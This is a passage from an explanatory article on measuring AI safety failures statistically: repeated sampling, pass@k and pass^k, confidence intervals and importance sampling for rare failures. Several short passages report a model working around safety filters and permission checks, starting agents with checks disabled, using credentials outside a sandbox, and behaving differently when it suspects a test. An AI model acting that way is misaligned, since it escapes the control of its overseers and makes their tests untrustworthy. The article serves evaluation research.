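Larsen treats the most common label among all the responses drawn for a prompt as the correct one, and these numbers depend on that choice. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single response matched the majority label of five responses 90.3% of the time, and three responses matched it 94.8% of the time. Both figures are somewhat too high because the five include the responses being checked. For example, if a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time and complies the other half, a response matches the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time on average.

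A bigger problem for safety testing is that the majority label doesn't reflect rare failures. If a prompt produces a failure 5% of the time, its majority label is a refusal, and a small sample will nearly always give the same label and contain no failures.

| Responses drawn | Majority label is correct | At least one response is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 14% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 23% |
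| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% |

Three responses are 99.3% reliable by Larsen's measure, although they miss the failure 86% of the time. A single response that reveals the failure counts as a mistake, because it disagrees with the majority. Larsen's sample sizes can show how a model usually responds to a prompt, but they are too small to find rare failures reliably.

Some of the instability Larsen found is also fairly harmless. With separate labels for refusals, partial answers and full compliance, the label changed for an average of 24.9% of prompts across the four models. This falls to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance.

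Much of the instability came from prompts about copyrighted material. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. The model's training had probably given it a clearer rule for self-harm. A prompt that drew 20 refusals could still have a failure probability of up to 14%.

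The judge caused some of the label changes. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 prompts, and the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only one prompt out of 643.

Full compliance appeared at least once among the 20 responses for 454 combinations of prompt and model, or 13% of the total. In many of these, it was common, and Larsen estimates that an attacker would typically need about two attempts to get it. This estimate mostly excludes prompts with rare failures, because 20 responses seldom reveal them.

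### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Engineers test electronic parts by heating or shaking them, so that faults show up sooner than in normal use. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) applies the idea to language models by repeating the same prompts many times at several temperatures. The study used 90 prompts from 18 risk categories and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B.

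Broadwater compared safety tests with three and 100 responses per prompt, both at temperature zero. In the three-response test, a safe response earned one point, an answer without a clear refusal earned half a point, and a harmful or incoherent response earned zero. Gemma averaged 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989, so they looked almost equally safe. In the 100-response test, 19.5% of Gemma's responses and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's were failures. Broadwater concludes that a test with few responses can miss large differences in reliability.

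The number of responses can't be the whole explanation. Drawing more responses makes an average more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, so three responses to each of the 90 prompts should give about the same average score as 100. Applying the three-response test's points to the labels from the 100-response test gives scores of 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS. Gemma's score is about 0.10 lower than in the three-response test, roughly six times the typical error from drawing only 270 responses. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the way Broadwater scored the responses.

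A companion paper, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), supports this reading. With three responses per prompt, 14.4% of all responses were failures and no model's failure rate was much below 7%, so a few responses per prompt were enough to show that these models fail often.

The three responses were less informative about individual prompts. For 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three was a failure. That share would be 63% if every pair had the same 14.4% failure rate, and 85.6% if each pair either always failed or never did. The actual figure is close to the second case, as expected at temperature zero, where repeated responses differ little. For every model, more prompts showed at least one failure when Broadwater drew 100 responses. But 100 nearly identical responses are a poor way to look for rare failures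 that users would encounter at temperature 1.

The comparison between Gemma and GPT-OSS also depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Counted as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent responses | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater told the judge to fail any answer to a harmful request unless it explicitly refused, even if the answer was safe. Such answers make up most of Gemma's failures, while most of GPT-OSS's are incoherent text. The gap between the models would therefore be different for a company worried about harm than for one worried about any bad output.

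### How much a test score moves by chance

An average over hundreds of prompts varies much less than the result for any one of them, but chance still affects it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues gave the same small models the same 440 unsafe instructions five times at temperature 0.7. The scores varied enough between runs that chance could have changed a researcher's conclusions.

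With one response to each of 440 prompts, the standard error of the harmful share is at most 2.4 percentage points. For the difference between two models it is at most 3.4 points, so a gap of three points may well be chance. (The true error is usually smaller, because many prompts nearly always get the same kind of response.)

Fraser and colleagues found larger differences when they also repeated the training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one version complied with 73% of the instructions and another with 82%. Random sampling of responses alone would typically spread five scores over less than five percentage points, so the training runs probably produced models that differed in safety.

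### Reading a system card

AI companies publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The same percentage can describe very different risks, depending on how failures are spread over prompts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that the model always complies with 8.5% of the requests and never with the others, or that it complies with every request 8.5% of the time. An attacker who tried each request 30 times would succeed with 8.5% of them in the first case and 93% in the second.

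With one response per request, a test can't distinguish a model that always complies with 8.5% of requests and always refuses the rest from one that complies with every request 8.5% of the time. Two responses per request begin to help distinguish them, because they would always agree for the first model but disagree on about 16% of requests for the second. A reader therefore needs to know the number of responses per prompt and how often they disagreed, as well as the average compliance rate.

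The same applies when a company reports the share of scenarios in which a model misbehaved. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. If each scenario ran once, 3.1% estimates the average failure rate per run. If each ran ten times and counted as a failure after a single violation, the rate per run could be as low as 0.31%.

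Some tests use many more attempts per scenario. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites 200 for one test of prompt injection in Anthropic's June 2026 system card. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The attacks were adaptive, so the 200 attempts didn't all use the same prompt. They give a better idea of what a persistent attacker could achieve than of how often the model fails on a fixed prompt.

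Companies also find rare behaviour by monitoring models in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it started further agents with permission checks turned off. All this occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, so a test of 1,000 responses would usually miss it.

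OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, stating that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

### Do results from small models apply to frontier models?

The studies of repeated sampling mostly used small open models, so their percentages can't be applied directly to frontier models, the most capable ones available. Larsen tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and notes that larger ones may behave differently. Even though Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B are similar in size, Llama gave harmful responses to about four times as many prompts in the 10,000-sample experiment. Differences in training can evidently matter a lot, so one can't simply extend a trend from small models to large ones.

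The effect of sample size does carry over, because the chance of seeing a rare failure depends only on its probability multiplied by the number of samples. Suppose a frontier model's failure probabilities were all 100 times lower than Llama-3.1-8B's. Then 10,000 samples per prompt would reveal harmful responses to about 11% of prompts, as 100 samples did for Llama. A million samples would bring the figure back to about 74%, but few testers could afford that many per prompt.

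A newer model isn't necessarily safer on every measure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

A commercial product usually has other protections around the model. OpenAI, for example, combines the model's own refusals with classifiers that look for harmful content and with later checks for misuse. Suppose a model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 1,000 responses and a classifier misses 5% of those harmful responses. A user would see a harmful response once in 20,000 attempts, and a tester would need about 60,000 samples from the whole system to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

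Testing the model and the classifier separately takes far fewer samples. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the classifier is no more likely to miss responses to this prompt than the responses it was tested on. A request phrased so innocently that the model doesn't refuse it may get past the classifier for the same reason.

Frontier models also increasingly work as agents, which produce many outputs per task. Angell and colleagues studied only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. If an agent produces 1,000 outputs per task, a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of outputs would occur at least once in nearly 10% of tasks, assuming the outputs are independent. Someone who gives the agent whole tasks would therefore encounter the behaviour much more often than tests of individual responses suggest.

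A frontier model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Drawing more samples wouldn't solve this problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested.

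## Is it better to test more prompts or to repeat each prompt?

A tester who can collect 1,000 samples can send 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. The safety studies described above support repeating prompts, because a single response is weak evidence of how often the model fails on a prompt. But a tester who wants to estimate the average failure rate over all prompts of some kind should usually try as many different prompts as possible.

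### Two sources of error

Suppose the tester picks n prompts at random from a very large supply and draws k samples for each. The average failure rate in the test can be off for two reasons: the chosen prompts may be riskier or safer than usual, and the responses to them may be lucky or unlucky. Let B be the variance of the failure probability p between prompts. Let W be the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single yes-or-no result for a given prompt. Averaging k samples divides W by k, and averaging over n prompts divides both parts by n, so the variance of the test's average is

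V = B/n + W/(nk).

To plan tests, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a model's average score into a part from differences between prompts and a part from randomness in the model's answers to each prompt. Repeating prompts shrinks only the second part, while adding prompts shrinks both.

As an invented example, suppose one prompt in ten makes a model fail half the time and the others never do. The average failure rate is 5%, B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. The typical error of the test (the square root of V) then depends heavily on how the tester divides up 1,000 samples:

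| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 |

If the total T = nk is fixed, one sample per prompt is best, because V = (kB + W)/T grows with k unless every prompt has the same failure probability. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different kind of average, assuming that new prompts require no extra resources.

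Repeating every prompt by default can make results less accurate than adding new prompts. In simulations for *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between test items caused about 80% of the variance. Running every item three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new items first.

New prompts cost money if an expert has to write them. If a new prompt costs as much as c samples, the best number of samples per prompt is about √(cW/B). In the example, this is about ten or eleven samples when a new prompt costs as much as 100 samples.

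New prompts also have to be independent of the old ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. A model that can solve one version of a problem can usually solve the others, so the extra versions add little information. The effect was much weaker for programming tasks from the same software project, where 20 tasks from each of two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random.

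### The chance of seeing a failure

Spreading the samples over many prompts also gives the best chance of seeing at least one failure. The proof uses Jensen's inequality: for a function that curves upwards, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. The chance that k samples of one prompt all miss the failure, (1 − p)^k, curves upwards in p. If p̄ is the average failure probability, then

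average of (1 − p)^k ≥ (1 − p̄)^k.

If n independently drawn prompts are each sampled k times, the chance of seeing no failure is (E[(1 − p)^k])^n, where p is a prompt's failure probability and p̄ is its mean across prompts. This is at least (1 − p̄)^(nk), the chance of seeing no failure when nk different prompts are sampled once each. The two chances are equal only if k is 1 or every prompt has the same failure probability.

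In the example, sampling ten prompts once each produces at least one failure 40% of the time. Sampling two prompts five times each does so 18% of the time, and sampling one prompt ten times does so only 10% of the time. Nine in ten prompts never fail, so a single prompt is usually one of these, and repeating it will not produce a failure.

The proof assumes that the tester picks prompts at random. A tester who already suspects a particular prompt should repeat it.

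### When repeating is better

Often the tester can't get more prompts. Many tests have a fixed list, and the tester may care only about the prompts on it, for instance because they are the forms a company actually sends to its model. If the list has N prompts and the tester uses n of them, the variance becomes

V = (1 − n/N) × B/n + W/(nk),

as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows for a related measure. Once the test includes every prompt on the list, the first term is zero and repeating is the only way to reduce the error.

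In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested programming agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real software problems. They ran 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A published improvement of two or three points from a single run could therefore be luck.

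One of these agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That implies a W of about 0.11. For yes-or-no results, B + W always equals p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.23 here, so B is also about 0.11. Averaging ten runs cuts the error in the agent's score on these 500 tasks from 1.5 points to about 0.5. If the tasks are treated as a sample of all similar programming work, the error falls only from 2.1 points to 1.6, because all ten runs use the same tasks.

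Repeats are especially useful for comparing two models on the same prompts. Similar models tend to find the same prompts difficult, so much of the variation between prompts cancels in the difference between their scores, but the randomness of the responses doesn't. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that this randomness was usually the larger part of what remained. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is typical. If two models each solve about half the problems, a standard test that ignores that they answered the same problems can separate them only if their scores differ by about 11 percentage points. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many samples per problem lowers this to between two and four points.

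Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeating each prompt. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model is always right or always wrong on each question, so W falls to zero but B rises to 1/4. The total is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature zero repeats can't reduce any of it.

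A few repeats also show how accurate a score is. Suppose 50 of a fixed list of 100 prompts fail in a single run. If half the prompts always fail and the others never do, the score of 50% is exactly right, but if every prompt fails half the time, its typical error is five points. As with the system cards, one response per prompt can't distinguish the two cases. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggests running every task once and a random subset twice. With 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 outputs, 220 tasks get a second run. If the pairs mostly agree, the tester can report a narrower margin of error. On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding test, this method gave narrower margins than picking runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, typically by about 31%.

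Finally, a few samples per prompt can mislead a tester who wants to know how failure probabilities differ between prompts. If every prompt fails 5% of the time and each gets ten samples, about 60% of prompts will show no failures and 9% will show two or more, even though all the prompts are equally risky. On average, the variance of the observed frequencies is B + W/k, which is larger than B, the variance of the true probabilities.

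Two samples per prompt are enough to correct for this. On average, the two samples disagree on a share 2W of the prompts, so half the observed share estimates W. Subtracting W from p̄(1 − p̄) then gives B. In the earlier example, the samples would disagree on 5% of prompts, which gives the correct W of 0.025. Identifying the risky prompts takes many more samples. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reduces that number by using earlier results to choose which prompts to repeat, but this leaves other prompts untested for a while. On a set of jailbreak prompts, it had tested only 26% of them after drawing as many samples as there were prompts.

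### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

The average success rate is only one way to score repeated attempts. A programmer who can check each attempt automatically needs just one of them to work. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over prompts. A company whose agent handles refunds needs it to work every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a prompt with success probability p,

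pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

For an attacker, "success" means a harmful response, so pass@k is the chance of getting at least one in k tries.

By Jensen's inequality again, random errors in the observed success rate make these formulas underestimate pass@k on average and overestimate pass^k. For example, if p is 0.2, pass@5 is 67%, but putting the success rate from five samples into the formula gives an estimate that averages only 52%.

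Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, avoid this bias by drawing more samples than k and averaging over every possible choice of k of them. If m samples contain c successes, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the unbiased estimates for one prompt are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k).

With three successes in ten samples, for example, there are 45 possible pairs. Of these, 21 contain no success and three contain two, so the estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%, and that of pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for each HumanEval problem. (If no sample succeeds, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, but the true probability may still be above zero, as the zero-failure bound shows.)

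Two models with the same average can differ widely on both measures. Suppose model A solves each task 50% of the time, while model B solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10%.

| Attempts | A: at least one succeeds | B: at least one succeeds | A: all succeed | B: all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% | 3% | 30% |
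| 10 | 99.9% | 83% | 0.1% | 17% |

The programmer should choose A, and the refund company should choose B. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest and pass^k is lowest when every task is equally hard, so the two measures also show how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

Real agents look more like B. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. If all tasks were equally hard for it, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%, but Bjarnason and colleagues estimated 52.9% and 15.5%. A tester therefore has to calculate pass@k for each prompt and then average the results, instead of applying the formula to the average success rate.

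The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in the safety tests described earlier. In a hypothetical case from *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), a model that solves three problems with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 overtakes one whose probabilities are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 at the eleventh attempt.

The measures can also show what training has changed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. Pass^k also rose, but pass@5 showed no statistically significant difference and pass@20 was almost the same. The training had mostly made the model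 more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

### Error bars for small tests

In 2024, most published test scores had no margin of error. Miller proposed adding one based on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. If a model answers a share f of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is f plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller also proposed wider intervals for tests with groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. On one reading test, accounting for these groups tripled the standard error.

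Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, agree that scores need error bars but object to calculating them with the central limit theorem. The theorem requires a large sample, and many newer tests are small because good questions are expensive to write. For each of 100 true scores picked at random between 0 and 1, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which researchers get by repeatedly resampling the test results, were also too narrow.

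The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all true scores. It is much larger near 0% and 100%, where most safety results lie. If a model's true pass rate is 95%, it will pass every prompt in 36% of 20-prompt tests. The standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 100% and misses the true value. Across all such tests, the 95% interval contains the true value only 64% of the time. The same problem occurs with 100 prompts if the true pass rate is 99%.

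Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval, from 1927, includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, using the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. With z = 1.96, this gives

(f + z²/(2n) ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

The other is a Bayesian interval with a prior that treats every true rate as equally likely. After s passes and n − s failures, the rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

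| Result | Standard interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 pass | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 pass | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 50 of 100 pass | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |

The simulation favours the Bayesian interval somewhat, because it draws the true scores from the same distribution that the interval uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian interval still generally did at least as well as the standard one. The Wilson interval uses no prior, and two later comparisons support it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the standard interval's coverage sometimes fell to about 60% in small samples, while Wilson's held up. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends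 Wilson for yes-or-no results. But in the example with 20 prompts and a true pass rate of 95%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only 92% of the time.

The Wilson interval works for one sample on each of many prompts, or for many samples of one prompt. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for a single task with as few as three attempts. The interval doesn't work for several samples on each of several prompts, because samples of the same prompt aren't independent evidence about other prompts. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points for 20 simulated tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

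With many prompts, the tester can avoid this mistake by averaging each prompt's samples and calculating the standard error from those n averages. With few prompts, this method has the same small-sample problem as before. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small groups of related questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage. Repeated samples of one prompt form a group in the same way, so that model suits them too.

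## Can rare responses be measured with fewer samples?

Measuring how often a rare response occurs takes many more samples than seeing it once. In plain sampling, the tester draws from the model as it is and counts failures. Rearranging the earlier formula for the standard error shows that, for small p, the tester needs about

k = p / (standard error)².

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Measuring it with a standard error of 1 in a million takes 10 million samples, whereas 300,000 are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Ten million samples contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 is typically off by about 10%. Measuring any small failure rate p to within 10% of its value also takes about 100 failures, and so about 100/p samples.

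### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling lowers this cost. The tester draws from an altered model that gives the rare response more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let P(x) be the probability of response x under the original model and Q(x) its probability under the altered one. Then

p = the sum of P(x) over all harmful responses = the sum of Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over the same responses.

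The second sum is an average over draws from the altered model, in which a harmful response counts as P(x)/Q(x), its weight, and a harmless one counts as zero. The estimate from k draws is therefore

(1/k) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the harmful draws.

The weighted estimate's average over many runs is exactly p if the altered model can produce every harmful response the original can. The tester needs both models' token probabilities to calculate the weights.

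Suppose a model gives a harmful response to some prompt with probability 0.001. Five hundred plain samples contain no harmful response 61% of the time. An altered model makes every harmful response 500 times as probable, so half of its responses are harmful, and each harmful response gets a weight of 1/500. If 250 of 500 draws are harmful, the estimate is 250/500 × 1/500 = 0.001. The harmful share of the draws has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points on a value of 50%, so the estimate is typically off by 4.5% of its value. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 samples to be as accurate.

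This is the best case, because all the harmful responses have the same weight. Real weights vary a lot, since each is a product over hundreds of tokens. If the altered model makes every token of a 300-token response 1% more probable, the weight of that response falls by a factor of about 20. When a few responses have much larger weights than the rest, the estimate depends mostly on whether they are drawn. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

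Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove exactly when the method works in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. For each harmful response, R is the response's share of the original model's total harmful probability, divided by its probability under the altered model. As the target becomes rarer, the estimate converges on the true value only if k becomes much larger than R for nearly all the harmful responses the original model would give. In the example, R is 2 with the altered model, whereas with plain sampling it is 1/p, or 1,000, for every harmful response.

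### How half the failures can stay hidden

Suppose the model's harmful responses are of two kinds, plain instructions and the same instructions inside a story, each with probability 0.0005. The altered model gives the plain instructions half the time but writes the story only once in a million responses.

In 99.95% of runs, none of the 500 draws contains a story. The estimate is then about 0.0005, half the true value, and the standard error calculated from the draws is only 4.5% of the estimate. The tester would report a 95% interval of roughly 0.00046 to 0.00054, well below the true value of 0.001.

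The formula is still correct on average, because rare estimates that are far too high balance the many low ones. About once in 2,000 runs, a story appears with a weight of 500 (0.0005 divided by one in a million). It raises the estimate to about 1, which would mean that the model always responds harmfully. But a tester who runs the test once will almost certainly get a low estimate.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes the same problem in safety tests of physical systems such as self-driving cars. When all the draws land in one of two failure regions, the results look the same as if the other region didn't exist. In a worked example from *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), the second region is 84% as probable as the first, but a thousand draws almost never reach it, so the estimate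 is about 46% too low.

Checking whether the reported error has become small doesn't solve this. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this check will probably pass by the time the sample reaches a size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however badly the altered distribution fits. They also estimate the number of draws needed as the exponential of the average of ln R, but this rule works only when the values of ln R lie close to their average. In the example they don't, because R is 1 for the plain instructions and 500,000 for the story. The rule therefore gives about 700 draws, when the true requirement is far more than 500,000.

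Taking some draws from the original model partly fixes this. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) shows that doing so limits the weights. If a tenth of the draws come from the original model, no weight can exceed 10. In the example, a story would then raise the estimate to about 0.02 instead of 1. But 500 draws would still contain no story 97.5% of the time, and in those cases the estimate would again be half the true value.

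*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) instead calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. The method first learns a region that contains every failure, then estimates the probability of that region. The guarantee requires that if an input causes a failure, increasing any of its values still causes one. This can be true of speeds or forces in a driving test, but the words of a prompt have no natural order from low to high.

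### Rare inputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it or because a given input rarely causes it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) classifies existing methods by which kind of rarity they measure. The tester can measure how common failing inputs are by changing how often each input is drawn, without changing the model. Measuring rare responses to one input requires changing how the responses are drawn.

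*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an early study of rare inputs by Wu and Hilton, tested estimation methods on three tiny models with one, two and four layers. The models ran at temperature zero, so each input had only one output. The inputs were strings of randomly chosen tokens of eight kinds, such as Python code or Spanish text. For each kind, the methods estimated how often the model would output a particular token next. The true probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, came from running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use about 65,000 model calls, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once with plain sampling.

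Importance sampling did best. One version favoured input tokens that raised the model's score for the target, treating each position separately. The other changed one token at a time and scored the whole input, so it could account for combinations of tokens. On the four-layer model, the second version was typically wrong by a factor of about 5, compared with a factor of 14 for guessing the same probability every time.

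The search often found no input that triggered the target, which gave an estimate of zero. To get these results, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a real tester wouldn't know those probabilities, since finding them is the problem the methods are meant to solve. They propose a way of scoring the methods that can handle estimates of zero.

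Importance sampling also fails when triggering inputs exist but nobody can find them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse, so no practical search could find an input that produces a given hash. But the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

They therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal state, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token. They split each of 65,536 recorded states into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which gave 4.3 billion artificial states to check. This method assumes the two parts are independent. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 9 on the four-layer model, which was better than guessing but worse than importance sampling.

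### Searching for inputs that fail

Kim and colleagues measured failures on school mathematics problems. They turned nine problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and made about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPT-OSS-20B with little reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A version counted as a failure if the majority vote over several responses was wrong.

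The failures were concentrated on a few inputs. In one template, 82% of GPT-OSS's failures occurred when a fraction was 2/7. In another, 81% of Gemini's occurred when an area was 35, because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

The ideal distribution for importance sampling would contain only failing inputs, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give the exact answer, but constructing this distribution requires knowing all the failures already. The cross-entropy method approaches it in steps:

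1. Draw some inputs, at first with every value equally likely in each blank, and record which ones fail.
2. Weight the failures by P/Q and calculate how often each value occurs among them.
3. Move the probability of each value a tenth of the way towards that frequency.
4. Repeat this for ten rounds, mix in some of the original distribution, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

If a blank has ten possible values and one of them accounts for 80% of the failures, that value's probability rises from 10% to 17% after the first round and to about 56% after the tenth.

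The savings depended heavily on the template and on the number of votes. The table shows how many times more inputs plain sampling needed for an equally narrow confidence interval.

| Model and template | Vote of 4 | Vote of 8 | Vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 156 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 0 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

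Apart from the first template with a vote of 16, the savings ranged from nothing to about 17 times. Larger votes often helped because they remove random mistakes and leave the inputs on which the model is consistently wrong. (The counts treat a whole vote as one model call, so a vote of 16 really takes 16 calls under either method.)

The measurements could tell apart models that look equally good on ordinary tests. On one template, GPT-OSS failed on 0.025% of inputs and Qwen on 0.061%.

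In practice, a tester may not be able to reduce the number of samples by as much. Kim and colleagues reported only settings whose 99% intervals contained the true rate in 98% to 100% of repeated trials. This excludes settings in which the method missed an important group of failures, but a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't exclude them.

The search also makes no progress until it finds a failure, because a round without one leaves the distribution unchanged. With 1,000 inputs per round and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that all ten rounds find no failures. Most of the failure rates in the study were well above 1 in 100,000.

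Eshra and colleagues avoid this problem by using a graded measure of severity, such as the length of a response. They keep the prompts with the longest responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as long, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass the threshold in each of three rounds, the final event has a probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000.

This method needs only the text of the responses, so it also works on closed models. With as few as 200 responses, it estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced excessively long output. Because the prompts came from an artificial distribution over token strings, the results don't show how often ordinary users would get such output, but they can be used to compare models on the same prompts.

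### Rare responses to one prompt

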